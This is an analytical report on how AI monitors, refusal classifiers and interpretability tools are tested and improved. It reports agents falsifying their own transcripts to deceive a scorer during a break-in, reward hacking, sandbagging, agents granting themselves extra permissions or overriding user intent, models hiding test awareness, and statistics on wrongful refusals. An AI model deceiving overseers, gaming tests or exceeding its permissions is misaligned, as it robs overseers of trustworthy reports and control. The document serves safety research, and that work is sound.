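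The better-known figure from 2025, a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic measured it on 5,000 real conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. That version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic got the harmless training examples from contractors, not from real conversations.

The 2026 version reads a request and its reply together, while the older one examined them separately. Anthropic tried it in a shadow deployment, which runs a monitor on real traffic without letting its verdicts affect users. During December 2025, the monitor flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

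Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in wrongful refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an increase measured on a sample of conversations, the second is a refusal rate on live traffic, and the two systems covered different subjects. Cunningham and colleagues give a fairer comparison, which includes a rebuilt version of the older design.

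| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply read together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small model added as filter | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe as filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third, though the final version refused slightly more than the two before it. Cost improved more, and Anthropic now estimates it at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Paid testers found serious weaknesses less often in the final version than in the older design.

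Anthropic learned from live traffic that its early classifiers cost too much and refused too often. The fixes came mostly from research on probes and cascades. Public data also predicted live refusal rates reasonably well. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two versions in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Their live refusal rates were 0.073% and 0.038%, both within a factor of three of that target. An outside toolmaker could have used the same collection to set a classifier's thresholds.

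### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of coding agents, a kind of work that independent tools seldom reach. The monitor reads everything an agent saw and did, along with the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Staff reviewed more serious alerts within 30 minutes.

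In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. If the monitor processed 20 million trajectories, it raised about one moderate alert per 20,000.

Some of the alerts were for behavior that test designers would expect, such as agents trying to upload files to the public internet. Others were much stranger. After receiving the same automated question, "What is the time", hundreds of times, one agent began telling the sender to delete the folder that holds its login keys. Test designers would be unlikely to think of this case, which OpenAI thought looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack.

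OpenAI also compared the alerts with problems that its employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all of them and found others that nobody had reported. This evidence is useful but covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice. If they had reported 30 incidents, catching all 30 would show only that the monitor misses no more than about 10% of similar incidents, by the rule of three.

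The absence of top-level alerts is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps no agent did anything that serious, or one did and the monitor missed it or scored it too low. Such cases are so rare that spot checks of unflagged trajectories would probably not show which explanation is right.

A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots or even conceal their misbehavior. OpenAI partly addresses this by checking each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

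### Watcher's design and tests

Watcher checks an action in three stages. Fixed rules come first. In Apollo's own traffic, they settled 55% of the actions, mostly simple cases such as commands that only read files. A small, fast model then checks the remaining actions and sends about 6% of the total to a stronger model for a final score.

Watcher is independently owned, but by default it relies on models from two frontier developers. The small model is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger one is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Apollo sees an advantage in mixing them because it has found GPT models too suspicious as monitors and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. Customers can choose other models.

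To measure how much Watcher catches, Apollo automatically inserted failures of a chosen kind and severity into real coding sessions. The resulting test set has 1,965 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) from 900 sessions. A researcher labelled more than 100 harmful steps by hand, and Apollo used those labels to check the language models that labelled the rest.

Watcher caught 92.9% of the failures with a severity of 8 to 10, and every one it missed was an 8. Severity 8 includes actions such as an agent giving itself lasting extra permissions, which may do little immediate damage but make the agent harder to control later. Watcher blocked none of the benign calls, which have a severity of 1 to 3.

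Apollo measured cost and delay separately, on 7,500 real tool calls from its staff's sessions. Watcher added 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and 6–8% to the time they took. A cheaper version added 1–3% to the cost, but it was slower and caught only 88.4% of severe failures.

### Auto mode and its real mistakes

Auto mode is the closest in-house counterpart to Watcher. Without it, Claude Code asks the user to approve many of its actions, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic tested how carefully people read the requests by hiding one clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

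The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from Anthropic's earlier test of auto mode on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. To measure misses, Anthropic used 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Auto mode missed 5.7% of the invented cases and 17% of the real ones.

| | Auto mode (Anthropic) | Internal monitor (OpenAI) | Watcher (Apollo) |
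|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Claude Code, for staff and customers | Coding agents used by OpenAI's staff | Claude Code and Codex, at any business |
| When it acts | Before an action | After it, through human review | Before an action, and in the background |
| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | About 1,000 moderate alerts, right or wrong, in tens of millions of trajectories | None on benign test calls |
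| Misses | 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 invented ones | None among employees' reports | 7.1% of severe planted failures |

The 52 real cases revealed a weakness in auto mode that the invented ones could not. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and auto mode would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Live use therefore exposed the problem without providing a solution, which is what one would expect if the science is the bottleneck.

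The gap between the 17% miss rate on real cases and the 5.7% rate on invented ones is also a reason for caution about Watcher's 92.9%, which comes entirely from planted failures. But the real and invented cases involved different kinds of harm, so realism may not explain the whole gap. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate on real cases could be from about 9% to 30%.

Customer figures can be even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful. The figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

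### What samples of this size can establish

Watcher blocked no benign calls, but only some of the 1,965 calls in its test set were benign. If 30% were, that is about 590 calls, and by the rule of three the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.5%. Even if all 1,965 had been benign, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 false alarms per million benign actions.

If Watcher had blocked none of the 7,500 real calls, they could have given a tighter limit of 0.04% on its false-positive rate, but Apollo reports only cost and delay for that sample. At 300 actions per session, the calls would also come from only 25 sessions, which makes them weaker evidence than 7,500 independent calls. Apollo does say that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions in day-to-day traffic, so the false-positive rate there can't be much above 0.1%.

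Developers' published tests can be just as small. Google DeepMind's attention probe flagged none of 812 harmless long inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.37%. Auto mode's 0.4% rate is based on about 40 false alarms, so its true rate on similar work is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. Anthropic's month of shadow deployment is much better evidence of a low rate because it covered live requests to a widely used model.

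Demonstrating a false-positive rate below 0.001% requires 300,000 harmless cases. No published test of Watcher or auto mode comes close to that number, although one large customer could supply enough cases for Watcher.

### Does live traffic explain the developers' lead?

The published miss rates come from different test sets, and nobody has published a comparison of Watcher, auto mode and OpenAI's monitor on the same records, so the figures don't show that the developers' monitors catch more harm than Watcher. The developers are most clearly ahead on cost and on knowledge of false alarms at scale.

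Live traffic is only one possible cause of that lead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and Anthropic offered outside testers bounties of up to $35,000. The paper's largest saving came from replacing the filter with a probe, which Apollo couldn't build for a closed model even if it had millions of customers. A developer can also run its own models as monitors without paying another company's prices.

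Apollo's work on Anthropic's auto mode shows how much an outsider can contribute without live traffic. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic recommendations and examples of attacks that auto mode had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested auto mode, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the withheld attacks, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

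By then auto mode had been running on real work at Anthropic, and live traffic had not exposed all these weaknesses. Testing with planted attacks exposed them in two weeks, and the results on the withheld set suggest that the fixes also work on attacks Apollo had not shared. The 7% applies to deliberately difficult attacks and doesn't estimate how much auto mode misses in ordinary use.

Apollo Research says it also learns from Watcher's customers by turning flagged sessions into test cases and checking whether a proposed change would have caught the problem earlier or avoided a false alarm. But customers can run Watcher entirely on their own servers, which protects their data and may leave Apollo without the records it needs.

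Apollo Research says that training monitors requires a nearly unlimited supply of trajectories with reliable labels, and that the supply must keep up as agents change. Developers have far more trajectories than Apollo, but even they have few labels for real harm. Anthropic collected 10,000 employee actions to measure false alarms, but its test of real overreach contained only 52 cases. Each case was included because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test left out harm that nobody noticed.

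## Interpretability tools

An interpretability tool needs access to the model itself, but customers of OpenAI and Anthropic receive only the text it produces. A monitor like Watcher can work from a record of what an agent was told, wrote and did.

### What the tools read

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Each time the model processes a token, every layer uses its weights to compute a new list of numbers, called an activation. Anyone with the weights can run the model and record its activations. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, whose weights are available to download, but for a closed model they depend on the developer for access to its activations.

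One simple way to build a probe is to compare averages. To detect cheating, for example, researchers record activations while a model cheats and while it works honestly, then subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation when cheating − average activation when honest

The probe scores a new activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for cheating and (1, 1) for honest work. The direction is (2, 0), so the cheating average scores 6 and the honest average scores 2. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is closer to the cheating average's score.

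A probe finds only what its makers were looking for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find concepts that nobody named in advance. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

activation ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × pattern 1) + (strength of feature 2 × pattern 2) + …

Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for approximating the model's activations poorly and for using too many features at once. People or language models then label each feature from the texts that activate it most. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, which is called steering.

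Interpretability tools are usually specific to one model. Each model's activations are arranged differently, so toolmakers generally have to retrain their probes and autoencoders for each new release.

It is also uncertain how well findings from open models carry over to closed ones. In autumn 2026 Goodfire reported that individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer, are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. If so, researchers could sometimes interpret neurons directly, without an autoencoder. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse by the usual measure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised this work but regretted that nobody outside the developers knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs, though the blogger expects at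 least some of it to.

### From a public interface to selected partners

Goodfire started with models that anyone could download. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a hosted interface for examining the internals of models such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Users could look up features and change the model's behaviour without retraining it. According to Longterm Wiki, the amount of text Ember processed tripled every month after the launch. In January 2025 Goodfire released its sparse autoencoders for two Llama models, so outsiders could use them without Ember.

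Goodfire later withdrew the public interface. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, published in February 2026, describes a platform that the company used for its own research and set up jointly with customers. In it, the company invited only "a few select design partners" to apply for custom models.

One likely reason is that Ember worked only on the models it hosted. A company whose own model kept making things up would need someone to examine that model and the data behind it. With the change, Goodfire lost a large group of casual users, who might have found odd failures, but worked more closely with a few demanding ones. The code analyser Astrée improved through the same kind of relationship with Airbus.

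Goodfire's work for Rakuten, a Japanese online retail group, is the clearest example of a problem that arose from real use. Rakuten wanted to detect personal data, such as names and addresses, in text from its customers. Training a detector on customers' real details would itself have created a privacy problem, so Goodfire trained it on synthetic text. The detector then had to work on real text in several languages, which tends to be messier than synthetic text because customers misspell street names and switch languages partway through a message. Japanese also has no spaces between words, which makes it harder to tell where a name ends. Goodfire therefore had to judge the detector by how well it worked on real text.

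Rakuten isn't a frontier developer, so this case supports the view that other users can supply the feedback a tool needs. But personal data is an unusually easy target because a reviewer can see whether a message contains an address. Reviewers can't tell whether a model was trying to deceive just by reading its message.

Larger models caused a different problem, because their weights and activations take up so much space. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so it has to be split across several AI chips. Its activations take up far more space than the text it processes. Suppose it has 60 layers and each activation contains 7,000 two-byte numbers. Recording every layer then takes 840 kilobytes per token, or 84 gigabytes for an agent session of 100,000 tokens. Training a sparse autoencoder could plausibly use a billion tokens, and recording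 even a single layer for that much text would produce 14 terabytes.

In February 2026 Goodfire described a system for recording activations from a model about 14 times as large as the Llama model in Ember. This work doesn't require a frontier developer's help, since some open-weight models are that large. Scale matters because a technique that works only on small models would be of little use to the companies with the most capable ones.

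Goodfire has also found partners who own the models they want to understand, so access is not an obstacle. One partner, the company Prima Mente, has a model that reads chemical markers on DNA. Goodfire examined it and found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease, which laboratories can check on patients' samples without trusting the tool. People can also check Goodfire's claim to have halved an AI model's hallucinations (made-up statements) by comparing the model's answers with the facts.

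In April 2026 Goodfire released the platform as a product called Silico, which now has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. Goodfire's researchers could explain a confusing result to a design partner in person, but a product has to work for people who didn't build it. Customers also have to trust Goodfire with their models. In May the company announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, which requires an outside auditor to check over several months that a company's security controls work. The certification makes Silico easier to buy, but it isn't evidence that Silico's explanations are correct.

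### Probes for cheating agents

Goodfire's work most relevant to AI safety is on reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward or passing score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents. Depending on the model and the test, 50% to 96% of attempts involved reward hacking. In some attempts, the model copied a solution from memory despite being told to work it out.

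The researchers compared averages on simple, invented pieces of code to find a direction for cheating. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by using a faint signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which suggests the direction represents something like the general idea of gaming a test.

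According to Goodfire, the probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. The probes also worked well on data unlike their training examples. They use little enough compute to run on everything a model does.

These results come from a setting where cheating is common. Suppose a probe catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. About 95% of its alarms are correct if half of all attempts involve cheating, but fewer than 2% are correct if only one in 1,000 does. Training runs are probably closer to the first case, since developers reward their models for passing huge numbers of imperfect tests. False alarms also do less damage during training because no customer is waiting. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run, or to find and fix broken or impossible tasks before training continues.

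### Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI

Goodfire's November agreement with OpenAI will let Goodfire's researchers work on closed models. They could then test whether methods developed on open-weight models also work on OpenAI's.

Less is known about Goodfire's terms than about the other three assessors' terms. According to the description Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses, but the description gives no end date, team size or number of reports. OpenAI has protocols for its assessors on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, but it is unclear how they apply to a company whose main readers are OpenAI staff.

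Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability, but he thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. Apollo has specific claims to check, such as whether training encouraged models to subvert human control, and it can report that a claim failed. Goodfire's job is to help the training go well. Goodfire also has a product to sell, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company. Counting Goodfire as one of four independent assessors makes the programme look larger than it is.

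Contract work may still improve the tool more than an independent assessment would. If Goodfire's platform flags a group of training tasks as possibly teaching a model to cheat, OpenAI's engineers can inspect the tasks, fix them and see whether the model cheats less. Goodfire would then learn whether its diagnosis was right, which outside evaluators seldom do.

The tool could also become less reliable if OpenAI uses its results as a training signal. Goodfire reduced hallucinations this way, by rewarding a model partly based on what its internals showed. A model trained to get a low score on a probe can learn either to stop the unwanted behaviour or to represent it in a form the probe doesn't detect, and the score falls in both cases. Researchers can guard against this by comparing the probe with a second one kept out of training, or by checking the model's behaviour directly. Goodfire will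 need such checks more as a contractor, because its clients want to change the model as well as understand it.

### What Google DeepMind did after sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether sparse autoencoder features helped with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Ordinary probes did better, especially on requests unlike the training examples. Even with full access to the company's models, the team found sparse autoencoders disappointing and gave them a lower priority.

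In December 2025 the team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and would instead choose safety problems where its skills gave it an advantage and measure its progress with practical tests. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic's researchers had weakened the model's internal signals linked to recognising that it was being tested, to see whether it would then behave worse.

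Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks fit this approach. János Kramár and Josh Engels, two of the researchers who announced the new direction, led that work. So the simpler tool reached Gemini's users. It gives a score for one kind of request and does not explain how the model works.

### Anthropic's translations of internal activity

Anthropic has gone further with explanatory tools such as natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

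This training does not directly reward the first copy for writing true or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a misleading sentence still allowed a good reconstruction. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they tried. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

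Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answer or written reasoning. The researchers checked these findings with other methods because a plausible description wasn't enough evidence. They also released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outside groups can now test the method.

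By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities. Its long-term goal had been to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

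One reason for the change is that older methods may be getting weaker. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

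### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face relied on what OpenAI's agents had written. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The agents had studied how to falsify their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

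An interpretability tool could have provided evidence that was harder for the agents to edit. Henry found no mention of interpretability or activations in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either. So nobody appears to have examined the model's internals, even though the company that built it had its own interpretability staff.

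This was partly a problem of access within OpenAI and partly one of immature tools. Henry points out that Google DeepMind's team had warned that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working as agents over long periods. But stopping the attack may not have required better interpretability. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running.

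### Why access has not been enough

There is strong evidence that interpretability is held back by the science as well as by a lack of access. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had their own models' weights for years, so their tools should be mature by now if access were the only obstacle. But both companies' interpretability teams gave up on a full explanation of their models as their main goal, and Anthropic still doesn't rely on its best tools as a first defence.

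The evidence about production use is weaker because there has been less of it to study. Anthropic published its translation method only in May 2026, and its monitors may improve a lot with another year of live traffic. Some interpretability tools have already matured in production, including Anthropic's probe for weapons questions and Google's probes for cyberattacks.

The results of these probes are easier to check than explanations of activations. A reviewer can read a flagged request and decide whether it asked for help with a weapon, so the makers can count false alarms and retrain the probe. But if a tool describes an activation as "the model suspects a test", a reviewer can read everything the model wrote without learning whether that is true. Running the tool on a million more activations from live traffic would produce more descriptions, but no reliable way to tell which are correct.

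*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field's methods need conceptual and practical improvements before many of the hoped-for benefits can follow. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo, METR and several universities contributed to the paper, so this view was shared by people with full access to frontier models and people with none. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes a similar point about monitoring in general, that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

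Researchers can get some of the missing answers by building a model with a hidden fault and seeing whether a tool helps to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a deliberately misaligned model, so they knew what was wrong with it, and had AI agents investigate it. Agents with the translations did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. A fault that develops by accident in a large training run may look different from one that researchers planted, and access to a developer's real training runs would help to show how different.

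## Ways to mature a tool without a frontier developer

An outside group that lacks permission to run a tool on a frontier developer's live systems can still hide a flaw in an open-weight model, study published conversations, use its own monitor at work, sell that monitor to an ordinary business or pay strangers to attack it. Each of these supplies some of the feedback that live use does, such as unforeseen inputs, complaints about false alarms or confirmed misses.

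### Looking for planted flaws

A planted flaw lets researchers count what a tool misses, because they know what an investigator should find.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

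The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did less well, and one that tried to steer the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

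These results could help the makers of two independent tools. Goodfire's sparse autoencoders for this Llama model gave little benefit overall, but in one version of the model they helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. Summaries from the testing tool Petri lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, partly because the agent relied on them instead of exploring. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so they missed many of the planted behaviours. Anthropic staff took part in the study, but it used no customer traffic, and anyone can now test a tool on the same models.

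Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by UK AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic that included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three had odd but harmless habits meant to mislead investigators.

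A second team of the same size had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right, the same score it would have gotten by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

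This was a hard test, because the first team was trying to defeat the second. The first team's models resemble those a dishonest developer would build more than models with accidental flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier game, with a different kind of flaw, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

### Do the results carry over to natural flaws?

A planted flaw may be easy to find because of the way researchers planted it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still depended heavily on the training method. The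 tools often did worse when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how an accidental flaw would develop.

AuditBench shows a similar spread. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. A maker who tested a tool on only one type of training could badly misjudge how well it works.

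In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave open-weight models tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from the public ChatGPT collection WildChat. An AI agent picked out unexpected answers and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

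Another AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three interpretability tools than with the conversation alone. The tools included sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, and all three had helped investigators find planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to find because they often show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one led to the other.

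The tools may still be useful for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. But their answers to such questions are hard to check. Makers should therefore treat success on planted flaws as a minimum requirement, not as an estimate of how often a tool will find naturally occurring ones.

Makers can also use the study's method to get better test cases cheaply. Each investigation cost about $1–2, and the correct answer came from rerunning the edited prompt, so no expert had to judge it. An independent maker could afford thousands of natural cases like these.

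### Goodfire and Ai2's open training data

Most open-weight models are released without their training data, so outsiders can't trace a model's behaviour to the examples that caused it. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes much more about its Olmo models. Ai2 (2026) says that Goodfire's study of how training changes behaviour required the training examples, copies of the model saved between training stages, the training recipes and the tests.

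The study concerned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs. Its makers wanted to teach general qualities such as helpfulness, but a model can also pick up other traits that are common in the preferred answers, such as emojis or flattery.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these lessons before training. They ran the pairs through a model and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active in each answer. They expected training to strengthen groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers and weaken those that were more active in the rejected ones. They then trained the model and compared its new answers with its old ones.

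Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (R² = 0.9). For changes tied to one kind of prompt, the figure was 58%. Many kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model had few examples to learn from. The researchers measured features with the same autoencoder before and after training, on prompts from the same dataset, so these results don't show that the method can predict 90% of the changes a user would notice.

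Ordinary safety tests also showed the most important predicted effect. Preference training improved the model's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this increase in compliance to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Many of the prompts in these pairs presented the request as fiction. One prompt quoted in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer.

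The method also found behaviour that nobody would have thought to test for. One group of pairs trained the model to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Testers can't write an evaluation for every such oddity, so a tool that can search the data without a predefined target has a clear advantage.

Goodfire tried several corrections. The one that worked most consistently for safety changed the reward that the model receives in training:

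new reward = old reward − strength × concept score

The concept score measures how strongly an answer expresses something unwanted, and subtracting it reduces what the model gains by learning that answer. Adding the score instead strengthens a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests. Goodfire tested the correction on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It generally increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the improvement in general ability.

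The correction worked much less well on narrower problems. After preference training, the model flattered people who sent it nonsensical physics theories, invented web links on sensitive subjects, wrote more of the dubious fan fiction and got better at naming the test that a question came from. Goodfire's best corrections reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the partial fall in invented links was statistically reliable. Bhalla and colleagues think such behaviours are too entangled with others to remove separately.

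Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, had even less success with Olmo's data. They studied an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They scored 25,000 examples for their likely influence on a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model still told people that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained that kind of phrase. Deleting all the bold type from the training data didn't make the model use less of it. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these behaviours before this stage.

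Refusal was the main exception, and it was also Goodfire's clearest success, so Goodfire's method may look better than it would on a typical problem. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Rosser and Lee used a cheap, shortened version of a different training stage. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a companion study of an older Olmo model, Goodfire also checked its conclusions by editing the data and retraining.

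Rosser and Lee had first tested their methods on a planted flaw, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A language model told to look for the bad examples found 97.3% of them, and removing the examples it selected cut the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. The same approach then failed on most of Olmo's natural habits, which is further evidence that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

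With Ai2's data, anyone, including an independent toolmaker, can check a claim like Goodfire's by retraining the model. Rosser and Lee could do similar experiments without needing anything from Goodfire or a frontier developer. But Olmo doesn't serve a frontier developer's customers, so the data can't show how often the corrected model's remaining faults would matter to them.

### Published conversations and coding records

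Public chat logs can supply some of the missing production data. To test how much, OpenAI's Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

For the three newest models, estimates from public conversations were wrong by a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old. Estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic were only somewhat better. The public conversations also revealed GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator, at a rate similar to the real one. So an outside evaluator could have found the same unexpected fault that OpenAI found with private data.

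For the six kinds of behaviour most relevant to agents' work, such as misreporting what the model had done, errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, so they don't much resemble an agent's long session of editing files and running commands. Sheahan and Carroll want public collections of agents' work that developers check against private data in the same way. Without that check, outsiders wouldn't know whether an estimate was wrong by a factor of three or a hundred.

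Published records also end with the conversation. The people who build a monitor can run it on a million old messages and count how many it flags, but they can't ask the user whether a suspicious request was innocent or what happened next.

### Using the tool at work

A maker that runs its monitor on its own employees' agents, as Apollo has done with Watcher, can get feedback directly from those employees. An engineer who gets a false alarm can explain it to the person who wrote the rule, and the two of them can try a correction the same afternoon.

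Even a small company can collect harmless cases quickly this way. If 30 employees each run ten agent sessions a day, with 300 actions in each, the company will have 300,000 cases in four days. But if one action in 100,000 is harmful, it will need about 11 months to collect 300 harmful ones.

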